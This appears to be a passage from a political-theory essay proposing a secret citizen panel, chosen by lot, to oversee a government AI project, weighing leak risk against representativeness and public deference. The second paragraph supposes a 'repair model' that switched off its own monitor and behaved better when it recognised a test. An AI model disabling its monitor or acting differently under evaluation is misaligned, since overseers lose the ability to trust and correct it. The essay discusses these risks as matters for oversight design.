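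The size of the panel matters too, because a smaller panel is less likely to leak but also less representative. Suppose each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63 percent with 100 members and about 11 percent with 12. But if one person in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of 12 will include nobody who holds it about 28 percent of the time, while a panel of 100 will almost always include someone who does.

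Members who read the file on the repair model would know that the model had switched off its monitor and that China was behind, and by how much. They might let the model work only on copies of the software, on an isolated network, until engineers had built a monitor it couldn't reach. They could still be wrong if the project had left something out, or if its engineers hadn't noticed that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. Like the Cambridge board, they would need to hear from people inside the project who disagreed with its managers.

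The public would learn only that, say, nine of the twelve panelists had approved. This is the blind deference Lafont objects to. But voters already have to defer to officials and a few legislators on matters that really must stay secret, and citizens chosen by lot have no career in the project and no party leader to please. The panel would oversee the project better than the overseers we have now, but it wouldn't replace public debate.

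Deference to the panel would be easier to accept if the panel had a narrower job. A large, open assembly could propose the rules, and Congress could debate them and make them law. The panel would decide only whether a particular use of the model met those rules. Voters could then argue about the rules themselves and would have to trust the panel only on the facts. The panel could also compare each certified summary with the full file and warn the assembly if the missing details would have changed the panel's own answer.

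Such a panel could work quickly if it already existed when the project needed a decision. Federal grand juries, which have 16 to 23 members and hear evidence in secret, can sit for 18 months. Congress could give a similar panel level 2 power, so its refusal would stop the project from using a model unless the president overruled the panel in a signed public notice.
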